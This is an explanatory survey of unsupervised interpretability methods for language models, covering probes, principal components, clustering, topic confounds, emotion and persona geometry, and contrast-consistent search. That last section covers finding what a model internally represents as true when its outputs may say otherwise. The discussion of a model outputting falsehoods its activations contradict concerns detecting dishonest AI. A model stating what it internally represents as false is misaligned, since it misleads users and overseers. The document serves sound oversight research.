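# Finding a language model's concepts without labels, and ruling out topic as the explanation

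## What it means to find a concept without labels

Label-free concept discovery is an area of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers use a general statistical method to find patterns in the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text, and only afterwards check whether a pattern matches a concept people recognise, such as grief or truthfulness. In the more common approach, people first label texts as having or lacking a chosen concept, and a classifier then learns to use the model's numbers to distinguish the two groups. In both approaches, a pattern that follows the subject of the texts can look exactly like one that follows the concept, because texts that share a concept usually share other things too, especially a subject and a vocabulary.

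### Activations and directions

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, which the next layer takes as input and revises. Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers usually average the activations of a text's tokens to get one activation for the whole text.

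A single one of these numbers rarely means anything to a human reader, but directions in the space often do. The standard example comes from word vectors of 2013, in which the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding one fixed vector turned a male word into its female counterpart. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which an activation h is a sum of one vector for each concept present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. A dot product then measures how far an activation lies along a concept's direction, which indicates how strongly the text has the concept.

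In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) partly explain why training produces such directions. They model a text and its next token as two expressions of the same hidden yes-or-no concepts, and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary next-token training pushes the difference vectors for any one concept towards being parallel. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that this proof concerns the model's last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. They also list exceptions to the hypothesis. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. They recommend asking whether the hypothesis holds for a given concept, at a given layer of a given model, on a given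 set of texts, instead of whether it is true in general.

### With labels and without

When labels exist, researchers usually use a probe. They take the activation h and label of each text, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score s = w·h + b is high for texts that have the concept and low for the others. The concept's decodability is how well this score predicts the labels of texts that weren't used in the fitting. A common measure of decodability is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

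Probes are easy to train, but one with thousands of weights can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. These tasks give words random labels to show how much a probe can achieve by memorising alone. A probe also finds only the concepts that researchers thought to label, and only as they defined them. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for white against black pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for the current player's pieces against the opponent's reached 99 percent. The activations encoded the board, but the white and black labels were the wrong ones for finding it.

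Blind recovery uses labels only at the end, to score the result. The analysis receives only the activations, one row of numbers per text, and searches them by a criterion that mentions no concept. It may look for the directions along which the texts differ most, for groups of texts that lie close together, or, as a sparse autoencoder does, for a dictionary of directions from which a few entries are enough to rebuild each activation. A high score is better evidence than a probe gives about how the activations are organised, because no label steered the search towards the concept. A low score proves much less, because the concept may be perfectly decodable and still account for too little of the variation for a blind method to find it.

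### Texts, activations and use

Suppose an analysis without labels sorts a few hundred stories into two groups, and one group turns out to be about grief and the other about joy. This result could be taken to show that the texts contain this split, that the model's activations contain it, or that the model uses it to produce its output. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

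The structure can be found in the texts without a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words it tends to appear near. Averaging these vectors over a name or a story discards word order, and no network processes the text. The averages still separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. They also distinguished twelve emotions, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories written by a language model that was instructed never to name the emotion. Stories about grief share vocabulary even when the word "grief" never occurs. A separation between grief and joy in a model's activations may therefore only reproduce one already present in the texts.

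Probes and blind recovery test whether the activations contain the structure. Lee and colleagues call this representation formation. By their definition, a concept is linearly represented at a layer if some linear readout of the activations predicts it, over the stated texts, with an average error below a stated tolerance. This is a modest claim. To show that the model's own computation also contributed something, the activations have to predict the concept better than the words alone, and they often do. When Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of places from their names, activations of Llama-2-7B explained 88 percent of the variance and static word vectors explained about half. However, much of the gain came from putting places in the right country. A predictor given only each place's country would have explained 96 percent of the variance.

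An activation can contain information that has no effect on the model's later computation or output. To show that the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes in the way they would expect from that concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They used separate experiments to test whether the concept is reliably present in the text whenever the direction is active, and whether changing the direction's strength changes the model's behaviour to match.

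*Decodability is Not Causality*, by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), reports a small experiment which suggests that a probe's weights can be a poor guide to what the model relies on. The team took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and broke it down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how much weight the probe puts on them, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The two top-200 lists had 22 features in common. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The experiment covers one probe in one model, and nearly all the flips in a sample the team examined went from "True"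 to "False", whatever the facts were.

Intervening on a direction can show that it affects the model's behavior, but not which concept it represents. For example, adding a direction that represents funerals to a model's activations would very likely make its prose mournful, and an experimenter who had named the direction "grief" would wrongly take that as confirmation.

### Degrees of blindness

Labels can enter a study at several points, some well before the statistical analysis begins and some after it ends, so a study can be "without labels" at some stages but not others.

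Labels can enter through the choice of texts. A child can sort a box of apples and lemons into two piles without knowing the name of either fruit, but whoever filled the box had already chosen the two kinds. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Because these stories were generated from emotion labels, even a method that never receives the labels will find emotion far more readily in them than in a random sample of the web.

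Contrast pairs bring the label in more directly, because whoever builds a pair chooses how its two texts differ, even without naming the concept. Jiang and colleagues define the ideal pair as one that differs in a single concept and nothing else, so that subtracting one representation from the other leaves the concept's direction. Real pairs rarely meet this standard, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting texts may be contaminated by whatever else varies with the contrast.

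Averaging by category also uses labels, though this is easier to overlook. Sofroniew and colleagues average the activations of all stories written for one emotion and subtract the mean over all emotions. This is a sensible way to get a vector for each emotion, but averaging removes most of the variation among stories written for the same emotion, so emotion accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains. Any analysis of the 171 averages therefore depends on the emotion labels used to group the stories, even if it ignores which average belongs to which emotion.

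A feature picked from millions can also match a concept by chance. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, without labels, had about 34 million features, some 12 million of which were ever active in their check. Nobody can read 12 million features, so the team searched for the ones they wanted. They wrote prompts about a concept, kept the features active on all of them, and threw out those also active on "negative" prompts without the concept. In one instance they fitted a classifier to examples of secure and insecure code. This kind of search is reasonable, but it uses labels and can turn up chance matches. Suppose ten of twenty texts are about grief, and each of 12 million features is active on ten of the twenty at random. About 65 features would then match the grief texts perfectly by luck. Real features are not random in this way, so the figure is only an illustration,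 but it shows why a feature found by search needs testing on texts that were not used in the search.

The last step is to name the concept. More than one name can fit the same direction, and further tests help to choose between them. Templeton and colleagues first noticed one feature because it was active on a misspelled variable name in a computer program, so "typo" would have been a natural name. But when they tested it further, it was inactive on typos in English prose and active on a division by zero, which contains no typo. They then called it a code error feature.

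Some studies keep labels out for longer than others. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a test in which each method must propose the five main concepts in a passage's average activation, and human annotations are used only to judge the proposals. This is stricter than an earlier study on the same kind of task, in which Movva and colleagues fitted an existing label onto the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both designs are legitimate, but they support different conclusions. A study built on contrast pairs can show that the activations reflect the difference between the pairs, but not that the difference would have stood out if nobody had looked for it.

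### When a funeral detector passes for a grief detector

Suppose a hundred stories of grief are all about funerals, and a hundred stories of joy are all about weddings. A direction that responds to coffins, hymns and black clothes will separate the two sets exactly as the human labels do, and so will a direction that responds to grief. An experimenter can't tell from these stories which of the two they have found. This is the topic confound, in which the subject matter of the texts varies with the concept, so a direction that detects the topic can be mistaken for one that detects the concept.

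The overlap need not be complete to cause a problem. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this by comparing two scores. Let T be 1 when a text has the concept, such as grief, and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for a nuisance attribute, such as being about a funeral. The pure score is s = T, and the mixed score is s = T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. Under the mixed score, every text with the concept gets at least 1, and every text without it gets at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every text with the concept above every text without it, and both have an AUROC of exactly 1. But if a text is edited to remove the funeral and keep the grief, only the mixed score changes.

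Klein also measured the effect in real probes. In one setting, the concept was whether a restaurant review praises the service, and the nuisance was whether it praises the food. The two agreed in 90 percent of the training reviews. Klein compared probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically equivalent in accuracy. Rewriting a review to change only its opinion of the food moved their "service" scores by 54 to 83 percent of the distance between the two classes. The nuisance doesn't need a natural tie to the concept, because selecting training texts in which the two go together is enough. Whether the writer of an Amazon review says "I" has almost nothing to do with whether the review is negative. But when Klein selected training texts in which the two went together, the probes absorbed the use of "I" at least as much as they absorbed negation, which is naturally more common in negative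 reviews.

Finding concepts without labels does not stop a method from mistaking topic for concept, because the correlation between the two is in the stories themselves. A blind method favours patterns that are large, frequent or easy to encode compactly, and subject matter tends to meet all of these standards because it governs which nouns and verbs appear in nearly every sentence. Scoring the results against human labels at the end doesn't catch the mistake either. If the stories correctly labelled "grief" are the ones about funerals, a funeral detector will agree with the labels every time. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) counts spurious correlations among the main weaknesses of models that discover concepts without human annotation.

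When Klein retrained the probes on texts in which concept and nuisance were unrelated, most of the systematic error went away, though some remained for the restaurant reviews. Balancing the texts like this requires labels for both the concept and the nuisance. The blind analyst is worse off here, having set both aside, and may not have thought of funerals at all. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because ten thousand more funeral stories would only make the estimate of the funeral direction more precise. A few hundred stories about people who grieve over a lost job or a failed marriage would help, along with some about funerals where nobody is very sorry. Crossed stimuli supply such cases systematically by pairing every emotion with every topic.

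## Principal components and clusters

The simplest methods for finding concepts without labels are principal component analysis, clustering, and multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from the distances between items. All three are older than language models, and analysts in many fields use them for a first look at unlabelled data. They work the same way on a model's activations.

### Principal components

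Suppose an analyst has an activation hᵢ for each of n texts. They subtract the mean activation m from each one to remove what all the texts have in common, leaving xᵢ = hᵢ − m. They compute the covariance matrix, C = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n, a square table of how much each number in the activation varies across the texts and how much each pair of numbers varies together. For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the activations along v is vᵀCv.

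The first principal component is the direction along which this variance is largest. It is an eigenvector v of C, meaning that Cv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The second component is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on. All the components are at right angles to one another. Each component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

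For example, four texts might each have just two activation values, which after centring are (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Each value has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2. The first principal component lies along the diagonal (1, 1) with an eigenvalue of 4.5, and the second lies along (1, −1) with an eigenvalue of 0.5. The first therefore accounts for 90 percent of the variance, so a text's position along the diagonal captures most of how it differs from the others.

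Shares in real activations are lower but can still be large. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applied the method to 385 directions for personality traits. The first component had 37 percent of the variance and the second 22 percent, whereas an even split would have given each about a quarter of one percent. The first seemed to concern intellectual competence and the second warmth, but people chose those names by reading the traits with the largest loadings. Shares like these are also typical of vectors that are already averages. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), for example, the first component of 171 emotion vectors had 26.7 percent of the variance.

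The sign of a component is arbitrary, because if v solves the equation then so does −v. The method also forces the components to be at right angles to each other, though the concepts people care about need not be. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different set of texts can rotate both components, so a concept may lie between them and match neither very well.

### Clusters and maps

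K-means clustering starts with k centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This lowers the total squared distance between the activations and their centres. The analyst has to choose k, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters, so it needs no starting centres. Under Ward's rule, each step merges the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance within clusters. The merges form a tree, which the analyst can cut at any height to get more or fewer clusters.

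Multidimensional scaling needs only a table of distances between items, so it works even when the items have no coordinates. In 1968, psychologists applied it to people's judgements of how similar trait words are, and found a social axis and an intellectual one. The classical version squares every distance to get a table D², then computes B = −½JD²J, where J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the row and column means. B contains the dot products between the centred points. Its two leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates of a two-dimensional map. If the distances are straight-line distances between activations, this map matches a plot of the texts on their first two principal components.

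All of these methods work with squared distances, so large differences such as topic tend to dominate the result. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) studied scientific abstracts. It describes the leading components as capturing broad facts, such as a passage being about physics, while finer distinctions may lie in components with less variance. Its linear classifiers told pairs of fields apart with an average accuracy of 99.8 percent in the last layer of the open model Mistral-7B.

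Format can also dominate the top component. In a case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at the twelfth layer removed the format from a model's response, so that it gave the answer directly, but left the core content mostly unchanged. Text length can have a similar effect because, in many models, the first token's activation is far larger than the rest and contributes more to the average of a short text than of a long one.

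### Scoring the result

Once the analyst has fixed the clusters or components, they can look at the labels. They can score clusters with the Rand index, RI, which is the share of text pairs on which the clusters and labels agree, meaning that both put the two texts in the same group or both put them in different groups. Random clusters agree with the labels on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index corrects for the agreement E expected by chance: ARI = (RI − E)/(1 − E). It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. Mutual information instead measures how much knowing a text's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. It also needs a correction for chance, since putting every text in its own cluster would otherwise get the highest score.

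The usual score for a component is the absolute correlation between the texts' positions along it and human ratings. A map's orientation and scale are arbitrary, so Procrustes alignment first rotates or reflects the map and rescales it to match a target, such as a chart of human ratings, as closely as possible. If X contains the map's centred coordinates and Y the target's, the alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q and scale a that minimise ‖aXQ − Y‖². The score is R² = 1 − ‖aXQ − Y‖²/‖Y‖², the share of the variation in the ratings that the fitted map reproduces.

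A permutation test checks whether any of these scores could be due to chance. The analyst shuffles the labels T times, often a few thousand, and recomputes the score each time, repeating any alignment. If k of the shuffles score at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is p = (1 + k)/(1 + T). A small p doesn't rule out topic as the explanation, because shuffling the concept labels also breaks their link with topic.

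The test also fails if the analyst searches for a match and reports only the best one. With ratings for 17 emotions, a random axis has a 5 percent chance of a correlation beyond 0.48 in either direction. If the analyst tries ten unrelated axes, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent, and in a model with 32 layers there are ten more to try at each layer. The analyst can correct for this by repeating the search over all components and layers for every shuffle, then comparing the real best match with the best matches from the shuffles. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the component and layer using some of the texts and score them on the rest.

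*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Repeating a blind analysis on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful check. Training can't explain a match found in the untrained copy, but the match needn't be luck, because an untrained network still passes on information about which words are in the text.

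### Clusters in BERT

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) is an early large study of this kind. It used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 to represent text rather than write it. The researchers clustered the activations of single tokens, so each cluster is a group of words in context. They drew 250,000 sentences from news articles and kept about 210,000 tokens. They left out function words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, partly because Ward's method needs around 400 gigabytes of memory for 210,000 points. They cut the tree at 1,000 clusters for each layer.

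People named the clusters afterwards. Three annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters from the last layer (87 percent) to be meaningful, with substantial agreement. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful if merged with their neighbour in the tree. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform, which shows each cluster as a word cloud with example sentences and can suggest labels from standard linguistic categories.

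Some clusters were about meaning, such as places in Germany, and others about form, such as hyphenated adjectives. Two neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, but one had percentages and the other sums of money. Another grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "mothers" and "aunt", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex. Of the 174 labels the annotators created, 152 were semantic. Leaving out common words probably contributed to this high proportion, since it favours names and specialised terms.

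Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 last-layer clusters with existing categories, and counted a match when at least 90 percent of a cluster's tokens belonged to one category. They found that the method often grouped words by their form. Parts of speech matched 30 percent of the clusters and capitalisation matched 23 percent. Near the model's input, far more clusters consisted of words that shared a string of letters, while grammatical categories were clearest in the middle and upper layers.

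The 87 percent figure is hard to interpret on its own. The standard was generous, since a cluster counted as meaningful if its words had any recognisable relation, from a shared suffix to a shared nationality. The annotators also judged only clusters from the last layer, so there is no equivalent figure for BERT's input vectors. Comparing the two would show how much the model's processing of context had added.

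### The assistant axis

Principal components are now a common way to study the characters, or personas, that chatbots can adopt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five instructions for each role, giving 1,200 responses per role. The team used another language model to remove responses that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations of the rest separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

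The first component of these vectors had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. Roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The team then measured where the model's ordinary assistant persona fell on each component. On the first, it was only 3 percent of the way in from the edge of the range of roles, whereas on the next nine it was between 27 and 50 percent from the nearest edge. This is fairly good evidence that the first component measures similarity to the assistant, since the assistant persona was not among the role vectors used to compute it.

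The role names had already shaped the data, as emotion labels do in collections of emotion stories. The components of persona space accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in the models' replies to ordinary chats, so an analysis of those replies without role labels might have found other components first. Asking every role the same questions was a sensible way to control for topic, but it did little to control for style, because a bard and a consultant answer the same question in different prose.

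*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured this kind of overlap for another set of persona directions. The overlap was 0.18 with style directions and 0.10 with topic directions, compared with about 0.002 expected for random directions. Most of the persona structure was therefore distinct from style and topic, but style was a measurable part of it.

Lu and colleagues also gave transcripts written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B to its base version, which has had no training as an assistant. The first principal components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and the team concludes that the axis probably comes from the original training on text. But both versions processed the same transcripts, so part of the similarity may come from differences among the transcripts.

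For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced the first component with a contrast vector they call the assistant axis, which is the average assistant activation minus the average role vector. The axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, and steering with either had similar effects on whether a model gave up its identity as an assistant. However, in Llama 3.1 70B, a related model, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others. They recommend the contrast vector because the direction of greatest variance may not mean the same thing in every model.

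### A map of emotions compared with human ratings

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) used multidimensional scaling to test whether models arrange emotions as people do. Psychologists often chart emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The resulting map was roughly V-shaped, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, much like the human chart.

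Emotion labels entered at several stages before the map existed:

- The texts were Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral.
- The prompt listed the emotion names and told the model to choose one.
- The analysis kept only comments that the model classified correctly, which was about 19 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 14 percent for Mistral-7B.
- For each pair of emotions, a classifier trained on the labels tried to tell their activations apart, and its accuracy on held-out comments served as the distance between the two emotions.

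The scaling used only these distances, and the study added the valence and arousal ratings at the end. The scaling therefore relied on prior knowledge of the emotions but not of those two dimensions.

Choi and Weber aligned each layer's map with human ratings by the Procrustes method and tested the fit with 2,000 shuffles. The fit was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, in 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14, and in 34 of the 80 layers of the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. At a 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about two significant layers in Gemma and fewer than two in Mistral, on average. The layers are not independent tests, though, because each one modifies the output of the one before. The human ratings also covered only 17 of the 28 categories, so each test compared few points, and a map that matched the ratings only on valence could still reach significance.

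In a second version, Choi and Weber did not use the classifiers. They averaged the activations for each emotion and measured the angles between the averages. The fit was again widely significant, so it doesn't depend on the classifiers. However, this version still used the labels to form the averages, and it filtered the comments in the same way.

The map also leaves out most of the structure in the distances. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of distances effectively fills, was about 17 for Gemma's 20 emotions. Twenty points equally far apart would give 19. Gemma's classifiers averaged above 90 percent accuracy at every layer, so most pairs of emotions were about equally far apart. The V reflects the small differences among those distances. Choi and Weber accept that the structure has many dimensions and claim only that the meaningful axes stand out from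 it.

The map may partly reflect wording. Comments labelled as gratitude are likely to contain "thanks", and a classifier could separate them from angry ones by that word alone. Gemma's high accuracy even in its earliest layers, where activations still mostly reflect individual words, fits this explanation. Mistral's accuracy was only about 55 percent at its lowest, which fits less well. Repeating the analysis on static word vectors would help test the explanation, especially since Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors already distinguish emotions in stories.

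### What labels add for concepts with many values

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. GPT-5 wrote sentences ending in a particular value, such as "Egypt", and the team recorded a model's activations just before the last word. Each method then had to find a region of activation space for the whole concept.

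To test a region, they sampled points s from it and moved the model's activations towards them while it answered unrelated prompts, using h′ = (1 − α)h + αs. Another language model judged whether the output mentioned the concept, whether it was fluent and followed the prompt, and how many different values it covered. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these four marks and runs from 0 to 2. The methods differ in how much information they receive:

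| Method | Texts | Labels | Score on Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, factor analysis | Only texts about the concept | None | 1.58 each |
| Differences between class means, two kinds of probe | Only texts about the concept | Value of the concept | 1.54 to 1.59 |
| Difference in means, one direction | Texts with and without the concept | Present or absent | 1.04 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | Texts with and without the concept | Present or absent | 0.68 |
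| Mixture of factor analysers | General text | Present or absent, only to choose a component | 1.40 |
| Sparse autoencoder | General text | Present or absent, only to choose features | 0.99 |
| Curve through the class means | Days only | Value and order | Scored on days only |

Principal components did as well as the methods with labels, but the set-up helped them a great deal. Every text was about the concept, so the mean activation was already a good marker for it, and the search region was centred on that mean. A baseline that sampled around the mean in random directions scored 1.39 on the same model. This baseline did substantially worse on the other three models, so the choice of direction mattered more there. The sparse autoencoder's low score is partly due to the set-up, because its region was centred on zero, and the other methods also scored lower without the mean.

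Prompting the model to mention the concept scored only 0.98 on Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, but generally did better than the other methods on the larger models. For days on Gemma-3-27B, however, the curve scored 1.93 and prompting 1.87.

Appapogu and colleagues counted outputs with values that were missing from the texts used to find the region. On Gemma-3-1B, principal components, which use no labels, produced fewer of these outputs than differences between class means, which do use labels, for all four concepts tested. The gap was largest for vehicles, where principal components averaged 37 and differences between class means averaged 73. Factor analysis, which also uses no labels, averaged 76.

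## Searching for truth with contrast pairs

Principal components and clusters follow whatever varies most in the activations. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is more selective, because it looks for a direction that obeys the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find which statements a model represents as true without using labels. They wanted such a method because a model can output a falsehood, such as a common misconception from its training text, even when its activations contain the right answer. Human labels are also of little help on questions that people can't answer reliably.

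### How the search works

The researcher turns each yes-no question into two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. One of them is true, but nothing in the data indicates which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation of the last token in each.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations. Without this step, a probe could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, which would meet the search criteria perfectly without showing which answers are true. Once both groups have a mean of zero, no linear probe can put all of one group above all of the other.

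A linear probe then turns each centred activation h into a probability that the text is true, p(x) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The search adjusts w and b to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Suppose w·h + b is 2 for the "Yes" text about cats and −1 for the "No" text. The probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.27. The first term is (0.88 − 0.73)² = 0.02 and the second is 0.27² = 0.07, so the loss for this pair is about 0.1. The loss would be zero if the probabilities were 1 and 0. To answer the question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.81, so the answer is "yes".

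The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving every text a probability of 0.5, but the second term, which rewards confidence, would then add 0.25 to the loss. Giving every text a probability of 0 would satisfy the second term, but the first would then add 1.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gave 0.27 to the "Yes" text and 0.88 to the "No" text would have the same loss as one with those values swapped. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, so they used labels to choose the sign but not to find the direction. They also outline a way to choose the sign without labels.

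### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. They balanced the two answers in every dataset. As a baseline, they prompted each model with the question and took the answer to which it assigned the higher probability, with the threshold adjusted so that each answer came up half the time. Averaged over five of the models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, the baseline 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels 83.7 percent. The averages exclude the sixth model because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

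The probes also worked across tasks. One trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy on the other datasets, even where the answers were "yes" and "no" instead of "positive" and "negative". This is evidence that CCS had not just learned which answer word tends to be correct in a given dataset.

In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions and wrong answers. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the baseline's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations seem to have kept the right answers even as the outputs became less accurate. However, they note that correct answers in the prompt had a similar effect, so the outputs may have worsened simply because the prompt was unusual.

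Most of the success of CCS seems to come from the contrast pairs rather than the loss. When Burns and colleagues subtracted one activation of each pair from the other and took the first principal component of the differences, accuracy was 70.1 percent, only about a point below CCS. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why the two methods behave alike. Let X and Y be the positions of the two centred activations along some direction. The first principal component is the direction that maximises the variance of their difference, which is E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY), where E is the average over pairs. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes a probe consistent. A direction with a low CCS loss is therefore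 likely to be one along which the pairs differ a lot, whatever it represents.

### Any yes-no property can satisfy the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object that nothing in the loss is specific to truth. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as being about animals, let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Consider a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0, and its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has zero loss, even though it answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to all the others. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign h to n questions, and only one matches the correct answers.

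They prove a similar result for imperfect probes. Wherever a probe's answer differs from h, they replace both of its probabilities p with 1 − p. The new probe gives the answers in h and has the same loss. For this proof they first had to correct an asymmetry in the original confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1.

Both proofs assume that a probe can assign any probabilities it likes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such probes may not be expressible, or that the search may never find them, and the restriction to linear probes does rule out many of them. A probe that only detects whether a text is about animals gives both texts in a pair the same probability, so its loss is never below 0.2. To exploit topic, a linear probe needs a direction that combines topic and answer, with high values for animal questions ending in "Yes" and for other questions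 ending in "No".

Laurito and colleagues describe how this could happen. If a model has a separate direction for whether exactly one of two features is present, a feature shared by both texts in a pair can create a difference between them. They cite earlier work that found signs of such directions. Truth is a combination of this kind, because it depends on whether the final word matches the question's correct answer. So the linear probe rules out most of the 2ⁿ properties, at least for questions outside the training set, but not the combinations that the model represents. The proofs refute the claim that the loss identifies truth, but we can't use them to predict what CCS will find in a real model.

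### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding their own features to the texts. They used three models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

One experiment tested whether unsupervised methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both texts in the other half. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Principal components and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The results of CCS depended on its starting point, and a substantial number of its probes identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy. A probe trained with labels could identify the sentiment, so the activations still contained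 it.

Words like "Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to cause this problem in real data, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was chosen at random. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods again predicted her opinion accurately but failed on the review's actual sentiment. They may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same result from the wording alone, by detecting whether the answer at the end repeats the word in her opinion.

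The effect was weaker in other conditions. A single statement of Alice's opinion had little effect on a version of Google's T5 model trained to follow instructions, and the team had to repeat it several times to get a similar result. In a third experiment, Alice never commented on the text being judged, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave wrong answers about companies too, while principal components and k-means mostly stayed accurate. On the original T5 model, CCS seemed mainly to detect whether a text was about a company, even when the prompt didn't mention Alice's dislike of capitalism.

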